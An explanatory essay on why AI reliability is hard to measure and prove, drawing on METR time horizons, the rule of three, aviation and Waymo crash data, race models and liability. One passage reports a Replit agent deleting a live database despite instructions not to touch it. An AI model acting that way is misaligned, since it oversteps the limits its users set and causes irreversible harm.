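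Equal proportional increases in time horizon also don't always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI and found little difference between those that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

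METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work because they come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. The people METR timed were new to the tasks, as a freelancer might be. In November 2026, METR published a new version of its chart with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations for METR to use, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. This is a gap in capability and not evidence of unreliability, because a model that never produces a useful design is consistent.

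### Does the lag disappear on a fixed task?

METR's figures also support an argument against the lag. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. If horizons at every success rate grow at about this rate, agents become more reliable at any given task. Under the constant-rate model, an agent that completes a task 80% of the time will complete it 89% of the time after one doubling, 95% after two and almost 99% after four.

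Users may not notice that an agent has improved, because they respond by giving it harder work. Someone who always picks the hardest tasks the agent can do 80% of the time will see one in five fail, year after year, however much the agent improves. On this view, reliability appears to plateau because of the tasks people choose to delegate.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a chart based on 50% success does not address reliable performance at all. He is right that 50% is too low for most work. But he acknowledges that METR's 80% chart has the same general shape, and the argument depends on that shape.

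The weak point is the extrapolation to success rates above 80%, where METR expects horizons to follow a similar trend but has not measured them. If an agent misreads its instructions 2% of the time, however short the task, and its other failures become rarer every year, its 50% and 80% horizons will keep doubling while its 99% horizon stays at zero, because it cannot succeed more than 98% of the time. The data up to 80% would look almost the same with or without this fault.

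Rabanser and colleagues gave every model the same tasks, so a shift to harder tasks cannot explain their results. However, an agent's consistency can stay the same even as it gets better at every task, as in this invented example.

| Task | Older model succeeds | Newer model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 20% |
| B | 20% | 80% |
| C | 80% | 100% |
| Average success | 33% | 67% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.57 | 0.57 |

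As an agent learns a task, it goes from always failing to sometimes succeeding, so its consistency gets worse before it gets better. Agents may therefore be becoming more reliable at each task even if their consistency score stays flat. But a flat score does show that users of the newer model still face many tasks with unpredictable results.

Rabanser and colleagues consider a related objection, that a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable. They agree that a model that never failed would be perfectly consistent, but point out that current models are far from that and that developers keep producing harder benchmarks.

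To find out whether reliability has reached a plateau, researchers would have to run each new model many times on the same set of tasks and publish the success rate for every task. Easy tasks would be the most informative. If agents are becoming more reliable, they should fail less and less often on tasks that older models solved 95% of the time. In a plateau, the failure rate on those tasks would level off while the 50% horizon kept growing. Five or six runs per task are too few to tell a failure rate of 2% from one of 0.5%, and the number needed rises steeply as failures become rarer.

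Researchers would also need records of what people delegate in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's internal data to report that the 80% horizon on real work inside the company grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. The data are valuable because they come from actual work, but they cover a few months at one company. If OpenAI's staff gave their agents messier jobs as the agents improved, the figure would understate progress on any fixed job. Sorting the records by type of job would help to settle whether this happened.

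### What adoption surveys can show

Official surveys show that AI use is spreading quickly. According to Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, 20% of businesses with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Among large businesses the share was 55%.

Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. The US Census Bureau used to ask whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and in 2025 about 10% said they did. Late that year it began asking about use in any business function, and the share rose to more than 17%. Most of that increase probably came from the new wording.

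These surveys count a firm once, whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or an agent handles every refund, so they don't measure how much AI is used. Nor do they measure how often it is wrong. The share of European firms using AI rose by almost half. If total use had grown only at that rate, a one-third drop in the failure rate would have been enough to keep the number of failures steady. Use within each firm has probably grown too, which would require a larger drop.

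The surveys also do not show whether a person checks the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this largely determines how much reliability a task needs. A programmer can reject a bad suggestion from a coding assistant, which helps explain why such tools became popular despite their mistakes. An agent that acts alone has no such check. One such agent, from the software company Replit, deleted a live database despite instructions not to touch it. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably could be useful when a person reviews its work but unacceptable when it acts alone. Human review also has limits, because people are poor at watching for rare failures.

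Unreliability was the most common concern about AI in an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people around the world, which Rabanser and colleagues cite. This finding doesn't show how many people rely on AI where a mistake would be serious. Researchers could find out by surveying firms about which decisions an AI system makes for them, who checks those decisions, and how many they later have to reverse.

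## Why is high reliability hard to prove before release?

Testing can show that a system seldom fails, but showing that it almost never fails would take far too long, because rarer failures take more trials to rule out. This explains part of the lag in AI reliability work, but only where the reliability target is extreme. Developers can usually run enough tests to show 99% or 99.9% reliability on a well-defined task.

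### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is:

chance of no failures = (1 − *p*)^*n*

To find out how high the failure rate could plausibly be after a clean run, statisticians look for the value of *p* that would make such a run happen only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives:

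*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*. For example, the Therac-25 in Tyler initially treated about 500 patients without a serious accident, which ruled out only accident rates above about 0.6%.

| Target | Failure-free testing needed |
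|---|---|
| 99% success on a task | About 300 attempts |
| 99.9% success on a task | About 3,000 attempts |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving | 275 million miles |
| One catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours |

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years of continuous testing, and a thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 340 years. A single failure makes the test longer because it raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

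The driving figure comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. RAND put the American rates for 2015 at 78 injuries and 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would show an injury rate below the human one.

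The small numbers at the top of the table matter most for ordinary AI products. A company can test a customer-service agent on 3,000 realistic requests, provided that someone can judge the results and customers keep making similar requests. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

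Tests can also expose a bad system in far fewer than 275 million miles. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source self-driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system had only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested, and it crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

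### Shortcuts that do not work for software

Engineers have looked for ways to avoid such long tests. In 1993, Butler and Finelli examined several of these methods in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and found that none could establish the failure rates that aviation requires.

One shortcut is a reliability growth model, which uses the falling number of failures during debugging to predict how reliable the finished program will be. Butler and Finelli concluded that these models still need far too much testing. Tests seldom trigger the faults left at the end, so testing reveals them very slowly.

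Another shortcut is to run two separately written programs, so that the system fails only if both do. If the programs failed independently and each failed about once in 32,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Testers could check each program in about 95,000 hours. But Knight and Leveson had found that separately written programs do not fail independently. Testers would have to observe joint failures to learn how often two particular programs fail together, and those would be as rare as the failures the shortcut was meant to avoid measuring.

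Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a clean record should lead an engineer to believe. Suppose the engineer starts with no opinion and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance of another *s* hours without one is:

chance of *s* more hours without failure = *t*/(*t* + *s*)

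A year without failure gives, by itself, only an even chance of a second year without failure. An engineer who had good reasons for confidence before the test can expect better odds. Littlewood and Strigini considered mathematical proof, careful development and experience with similar products as sources of that confidence, but judged that these could not support claims of such high reliability either. A proof, for instance, shows that a program matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong.

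The software may be reliable enough, but nobody can know that before release. Regulators have had to approve some of it anyway. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, and *Design for Validation* quotes its head of avionics, Brian Perry, admitting that there were limits to what the authority could verify about the aircraft's software.

### How airliners became reliable

Airliners have an excellent safety record all the same. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), John Downer, a sociologist who studies technological risk, tries to explain how. He argues that engineers' tests and models always rest on assumptions about the world, and that some of those assumptions will be wrong in ways nobody can detect in advance.

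His earlier paper, *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), examines one such case. In April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large section of its roof at 24,000 feet, and a flight attendant died. Engineers had expected that a crack in the fuselage would stop at a reinforcing strip and let the air out harmlessly. Tests had supported this, but they had not reproduced the effects of salt air and tens of thousands of short flights, which had caused many tiny cracks along the rivets that then joined up.

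In Downer's account, airliners became reliable because manufacturers change their designs slowly, airlines fly them for decades, and investigators study each crash closely. Long service exposes wrong assumptions, and the corrections still apply to the next aircraft because it resembles the last one. Confidence in a new airliner depends on this similarity. Flight hours alone would not be enough, since a type that flew 30 million hours a year would need a century to reach 3 billion.

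Many of aviation's lessons also came from fatal crashes. Two Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in flight in 1954 before engineers properly understood how repeated pressurisation weakens a cabin. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) contrasts airliners with nuclear reactors, which are too few to accumulate comparable experience. Society also could not tolerate enough reactor accidents to learn from them in the same way.

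Even aviation's safety record depends on continued care. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer found the blowout ominous because it was caused by a simple, preventable error in manufacturing or maintenance, not a gap in engineers' knowledge.

### Why AI developers cannot easily take the same route

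AI services accumulate operating experience faster than aircraft do. A chatbot that answers 10 million requests a day will answer 3 billion in 300 days. But people check few of those answers, and the total combines different versions of the model and very different uses.

When engineers replace a pump on an airliner, they can work out which other parts it affects. Retraining a large language model can change its response to any request, so developers have less reason to assume that the old version's record applies to the new one. Without that assumption, they have to restart the count of failure-free trials from zero. A company that replaces its model every three months never has more than three months of evidence about the current one. Developers can rerun thousands of old tests overnight, which no aircraft manufacturer could do with test flights, but those tests catch only the kinds of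 failure they already know about.

Reliability is also hard to prove when a model's use changes. A good record of drafting emails is little evidence of how a model will manage a bank account. Downer argued in a 2010 paper that accidents caused by gaps in knowledge are more likely in highly innovative systems. A general-purpose model that gets new tools every few months is such a system.

### What robotaxi crashes can settle

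Robotaxis are a better test of reliability than most AI systems, because a crash is easier to recognise than a wrong answer and one operator, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, publishes its mileage. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo has since published its own figures for over 270 million miles. The most independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund.

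| Comparison | Driverless miles | Result compared with human drivers | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections | Peer-reviewed journal |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to police | IIHS |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer with serious injury or death | The company |

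IIHS researchers read the crash descriptions that companies had sent to the federal road-safety regulator and judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of the crashes to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where there were few crashes, it was 4% higher.

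Critics question whether it is fair to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, because some people drive old cars and the results may mainly reflect automatic emergency braking (Infobae, *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes*, 2026). Insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles help to answer this objection. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern assistance systems.

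Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report, as it explains in *Safety Impact*. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the rates as 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and, after this adjustment, 3.77 for human drivers. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

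Empty cars make it harder to compare injury rates between robotaxis and human drivers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a robotaxi with no passenger, so nobody inside it could be hurt. This accounted for about 42% of the gap between robotaxis and human drivers in the share of crashes that injured someone. But it cannot explain the 93% reduction that Waymo reports in crashes that injure pedestrians.

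Together, the studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers. The company's figures for serious injuries are also hard to explain by chance, since they imply about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 57.

Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to show whether its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the national rate, 271 million miles of human driving would involve about three deaths, so by the rule of three, even a record with no deaths would barely show that Waymo's rate is no higher. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a fatal crash in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was struck by another car. Counting only that death gives an upper bound of about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human rate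 of about 1.1. The comparison is rough because the national figure includes freeways and rural roads, and the motorcyclist's death may not have been Waymo's fault. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company lacks the mileage to report fatal crashes separately.

The data show even less about other robotaxi companies, which do not publish their driverless mileage. Waymo's results for city streets also do not apply to freeways. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service to fix how its cars handled construction sites, although federal records showed no crashes at freeway construction sites in Phoenix. Safety engineers recommend acting on a hazard before anyone is hurt, but the pause also shows that millions of miles on city streets had not prepared the cars for every freeway condition.

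### The case for gradual release

A developer cannot find every failure by delaying release if some failures appear only in use. OpenAI has argued since at least 2023 that laboratory work cannot reveal every way people will use or misuse a system, so companies should release systems in stages and learn from each stage. Kalra and Paddock's calculation supports a similar conclusion for cars, since test-driving alone cannot establish their safety before the public uses them. Delay can also lead to more deaths if the new system is already safer than the one it would replace.

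The rule of three can help developers decide how large each stage should be. After *n* tasks without a failure, about 3*m*/*n* of the next *m* tasks would fail at the upper bound. A developer should therefore be prepared for three failures if the next stage has as many tasks as all those so far, and 300 if it has 100 times as many. By a widely quoted estimate, ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users about two months after its launch in November 2022. The argument for gradual release is a poor defence of growth that fast, because developers have little time to learn from one stage before the next begins.

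Whether early release is reasonable also depends on who bears the risk. People choose to use a coding assistant or ride in a robotaxi, but the pedestrians a robotaxi passes have not agreed to take part in a test. Neither had Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car in Arizona. Developers therefore need stronger evidence of reliability before exposing bystanders than before exposing informed volunteers.

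Early failures should also be small and reversible. Waymo could suspend its freeway service within a day, but a company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. Releasing a system to only a few users at first is no protection if one of them could use it to cause a catastrophe. Downer's objection to learning from reactor accidents applies here too.

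Finally, someone has to record the failures. American robotaxi companies have had to report crashes to the federal regulator since 2021, but IIHS president David Harkey says the reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies also describe driverless operation differently. When Jang selected the 2021–2024 reports that listed no driver or operator, 455 of the 456 crashes were Waymo's, because its former rival Cruise had listed a remote operator instead.

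The companies also write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to classify the crashes from these descriptions. Data on where the vehicles made contact indicated that the robotaxi had hit the other vehicle in 26 cases, but the model identified only seven. Records of chatbot errors are likely to be much less complete, since a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to report it.

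## How do deployment incentives affect reliability work?

Software sellers often have good commercial reasons to release a product before it is reliable. They earn money sooner and can fix faults later, while customers bear much of the loss those faults cause until then. Competition can strengthen this incentive, although customers who refuse to pay for unreliable products weaken it. AI companies' own policies show that competition affects their safety commitments, but the main report that it has shortened testing relies on unnamed sources.

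### Why sellers release software early

A carmaker that finds a fault in a million cars has to repair every one of them, so a $50 repair costs $50 million. A software company can send one correction, or patch, to a million customers at almost no extra cost. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) uses an economic model to study this difference. It finds that cheap patching gives a seller a reason to release a product early, with more faults, and repair it once it has more customers. In the model, a company that invests more in patching can also enter the market sooner.

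A seller's interests can differ from its users'. In a hypothetical case, a company can release a product now or test it for three more months. Each failure costs the company $1,000 in refunds and support, and costs the user $10,000.

| | Release now | Test for three more months |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1,000 | 200 |
| Cost of failures to the company | $1 million | $0.2 million |
| Profit the company loses by waiting | – | $2 million |
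| **Company's total cost** | **$1 million** | **$2.2 million** |
| Cost of failures to users | $10 million | $2 million |
| Benefit users lose by waiting | – | $3 million |
| **Users' total cost** | **$10 million** | **$5 million** |

The company saves $1.2 million by releasing now, but its users lose an extra $5 million.

Early release can also be better for the company and its users together. If each failure cost the user only $3,000, releasing now would cost them $4 million in total, compared with $5.8 million for waiting. The 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* concludes that a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. One likely reason is that a monopolist does not count everything users lose by waiting, such as the $3 million in the example. The 2003 version finds that, under competition, the firm whose product is worth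 more to customers releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but the firm also spends more on patches.

Many AI companies run their models themselves and sell access over the internet. *Patching the Cloud* models software sold in this way. A vendor that runs the software itself bears more of the cost of defects than one whose customers install it, but in the model it still earns most by releasing earlier, with more defects, and fixing a smaller share of them. Shifting some of the cost of failures to the seller therefore does not always delay release.

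These models show what a profit-seeking company would do under certain assumptions, not what companies have done. They also assume that a patch works, but retraining a language model can have side effects, so an AI developer that plans to fix its product later takes a bigger risk than an ordinary software company with the same plan.

### Buyers who cannot see reliability

The computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity in software as technical difficulties do. He pointed to three features of software markets: a product often becomes more valuable as more people use it, the first copy costs far more than the rest, and switching products is expensive for customers. Together, these features tend to produce one dominant company, so sellers gain a lot by entering the market early. Shipping a product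 quickly and getting it right by the third version can then be rational. AI services fit this description only partly, because a business can often switch AI models more easily than operating systems.

Anderson also applied George Akerlof's theory of the used-car market. Suppose that 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each, 100 bad ones are worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers can tell them apart. Buyers who expect an even chance of getting a good car will pay $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars are left and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a buyer who can't tell whether an AI agent fails on 1% of tasks or 5% won't pay extra for the better one, so its developer has less reason to spend money on making it more reliable.

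*Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a post on the blog Financial Cryptography, objects that Akerlof's theory requires sellers to know more than buyers, while sellers of security products may be just as ignorant. It cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. The survey asked users of the controls, so it does not show what the sellers knew.

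AI developers probably only partly know how reliable their products are. They have internal tests and usage records that customers never see, but even they have few good measurements of rare failures. A law requiring sellers to publish reliability figures would help buyers if the sellers already have those figures. Otherwise, someone has to pay for the measurements first.

Customers will soon notice if an agent fails on one task in five, but they could use one that fails on one task in 1,000 for months before discovering the problem. Markets are therefore likely to reward early gains in reliability more than later ones.

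### When competitors race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. The paper is about catastrophe rather than everyday reliability, but its model shows why competitors might drop precautions they would all prefer to keep.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The larger *μ* is, the more skill matters relative to risk-taking. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. If *e* is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

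Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

*εse*/*μ* = *ε*/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

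If the result is above 1, the teams take every precaution. With five teams, *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of all three formulas with *μ* = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
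|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and having fewer teams usually does too. More information raises it in these cases, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take chances. More teams can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability, because only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

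In the model, precautions are only a disadvantage and there can be only one winner. In an ordinary market, however, reliability may help a company win customers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that competition can create pressure to take risks, but adds that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applied similar reasoning to three AI companies. In Gan's model, competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend this to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4%. Requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety research instead of 5% would reduce that chance only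 to 54%. Restraint by a single company would also achieve much less than the common rule, because its rivals would only partly slow down.

The figures of 18 months and 75% come from a hypothetical scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of competition to the level that would make companies choose the assumed speed. Because the model assumes that AI companies are racing, it can show only what might follow if they are.

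Gan finds that if every company published all its findings at once, the companies would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. The apparent conflict with Armstrong and colleagues arises because the two models involve different kinds of information. In the earlier model, teams learn how capable their rivals are but not how to match them, so they can use the information to decide when to take risks, and the prize for winning remains.

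Some experimental evidence also supports the idea that relative position matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. The experiment does not show how large this effect is inside a company.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

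Civil aviation has some of the strongest safety institutions of any industry, but they did not withstand commercial pressure during the development of the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had larger engines than its predecessor, and their position made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. On 29 October 2018, MCAS acted on a false sensor reading and forced a Lion Air jet into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines jet, killing 157.

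An 18-month congressional investigation collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Its report, House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that Boeing was under great financial pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. Boeing made extensive efforts to cut costs, keep to its schedule and avoid slowing the production line. The report identifies several decisions that made the aircraft more dangerous:

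- In June 2013, staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid stricter certification requirements and extra pilot training.
- Boeing let a single sensor activate MCAS, although the aircraft had two sensors of that type. It also did not classify the software as critical to safety, which would have brought closer scrutiny.
- The company expected pilots to correct any malfunction but did not tell them that MCAS existed.
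- In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Boeing did not share the result with the regulator or its customers, and no rule required it to.
- Boeing kept delivering aircraft after it knew that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of them.

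The commercial motive is clearest in pilot training. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports the House committee's view that Boeing decided against extra simulator training partly to win orders, because skipping it made the jet cheaper for airlines to operate. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required simulator training, so a design change that pilots needed to practise could cost Boeing money on every jet it sold to Southwest.

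The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the checking to authorised Boeing employees. One of them agreed with the 2013 plan. In 2016 another raised concerns inside the company about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, both central to the two crashes. He did not tell the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design. FAA managers had also sided with Boeing against their own technical experts in several disputes over other designs. In a draft survey of the agency's aviation safety staff, 49% of respondents believed safety concerns would not be addressed.

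The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and both Boeing and the FAA have maintained that the certification complied with the rules. Maintenance also played a part in the Lion Air crash. A mechanic had fitted a faulty refurbished sensor to the jet, and the crew of its previous flight did not record how they had overcome the same problem. Some people blamed the pilots, but Dan Carey, then president of the American Airlines pilots' union, called it "presumptuous" to claim that such accidents would not happen to pilots trained in the United States. The claim he criticized is another case of distancing through differencing, because MCAS could respond to a bad sensor wherever the crew had trained.

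The crashes cost Boeing billions of dollars and led regulators to ground its best-selling jet, according to *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020). The prospect of such losses did not prevent the decisions that led to them. The savings on training and time were immediate and easy to count, while a crash probably seemed unlikely to the people who made those decisions.

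### Evidence from AI companies

In the best-known report of shortened testing, the Financial Times wrote in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers days to assess its newest models, down from months. Its sources were eight unnamed people familiar with the testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

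Both accounts could be true, because automated tests are fast but can miss dangers nobody has written a test for. Outsiders would need to know what the testers examined, what they had no time for, and how many serious faults appeared after release.

Written policies are firmer evidence of how competition affects commitments. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

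In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. The company now relies more on safety roadmaps and risk reports.

These changes fit the race models, in which each competitor's precautions depend on what the others do. They do not show that either company has released a system with weaker safeguards as a result. They also concern severe risks, so they are weak evidence of how much effort companies put into making ordinary AI products dependable.

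Data on that effort are poor. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated in 2024 that about 2% of AI research articles from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. The estimate leaves out unpublished work at companies, and safety research is not the same as reliability research. In 2023 OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of very advanced AI. Fortune reported the next year, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received that much, and OpenAI has since disbanded it. Companies rarely publish comparable figures for staff or spending. The 5% share of computing power that Gan assigns to safety is an assumption.

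Kroll and colleagues' claim that safety reviewers at AI companies have no veto also needs better evidence. A fair test would cover a sample of release decisions, including those in which reviewers delayed or stopped a product.

### Why companies might invest in reliability anyway

Paying customers want reliable AI. A business cannot let an agent that often makes mistakes issue refunds or change medical records unattended, so a developer that makes its agents reliable enough for this work can sell to customers its rivals cannot serve. Failures also force sellers to give refunds, lose them contracts and damage their reputations. The recent improvements in following rules and in matching confidence to accuracy are consistent with this demand but do not prove that it caused them.

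Early sales can also pay for repairs. A company with no revenue has less to spend on testing, and some failures appear only in use. In the model by Arora and colleagues, the company that releases first with more bugs may still serve its customers better, because they get the product sooner and more support afterwards.

This argument works best when the customer suffers the failure, notices it and can trace it to the product. A programmer whose coding assistant keeps breaking the build will switch to another. The argument is weaker when the failure hurts someone else. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people who would pay $100 to protect their own computers would hardly pay $1 to stop criminals from using those computers to attack someone else. A company that screens job applicants with AI may never learn which good candidates the system rejected, and those candidates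 are not the AI vendor's customers.

### Liability, insurance and audits

Liability makes a seller pay for harm that would otherwise fall on others. In the invented example, the company would prefer to keep testing if it had to compensate users for more than 15% of their losses, because compensation for the 800 avoidable failures would then exceed the $2 million in profit it loses by waiting.

When American customers disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove them wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson reports that banks in those three countries became careless and eventually had epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. The countries' banks differed in other ways, but the comparison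 suggests that liability can make a company's safety spending more effective, as well as changing how much it spends.

The threat of liability has to be credible, as it seldom was for steamboat owners. A person harmed by an AI system may also struggle to show what went wrong, or whether the developer or the business that used the system was responsible. The European Union's revised product liability directive addresses part of this problem by treating software as a product and making defects easier for some claimants to prove. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, so it is too new to show whether liability improves AI reliability. If a catastrophe cost more than the company was worth, no ordinary lawsuit could recover the full amount.

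Insurers can turn a distant risk of liability into a yearly bill. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sold policies that included regular inspections. Because it had to pay when an insured boiler exploded, it had a financial reason to find weak ones. An owner could also learn something about a boiler's condition, which was otherwise hard to judge, from whether the company would insure it. But insurance alone did not make American boilers safe, since explosions were still killing hundreds of people in 1905.

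Insurers have moved both to cover AI-related losses and to exclude them. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover, through a company called Armilla, for certain losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Later that year the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use the exclusions.

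The new cover could reward reliability if the insurer tests each product and charges less for the more reliable ones. An insurer that excludes AI claims has no such reason to inspect products, although the exclusion may make business customers more cautious. Insuring AI is also difficult because a faulty update to a widely used model could harm 10,000 customers on the same day, whereas a bad boiler usually damaged one site. An insurer would need enough money to pay all those customers at once, and it has little experience to base its risk estimate on.

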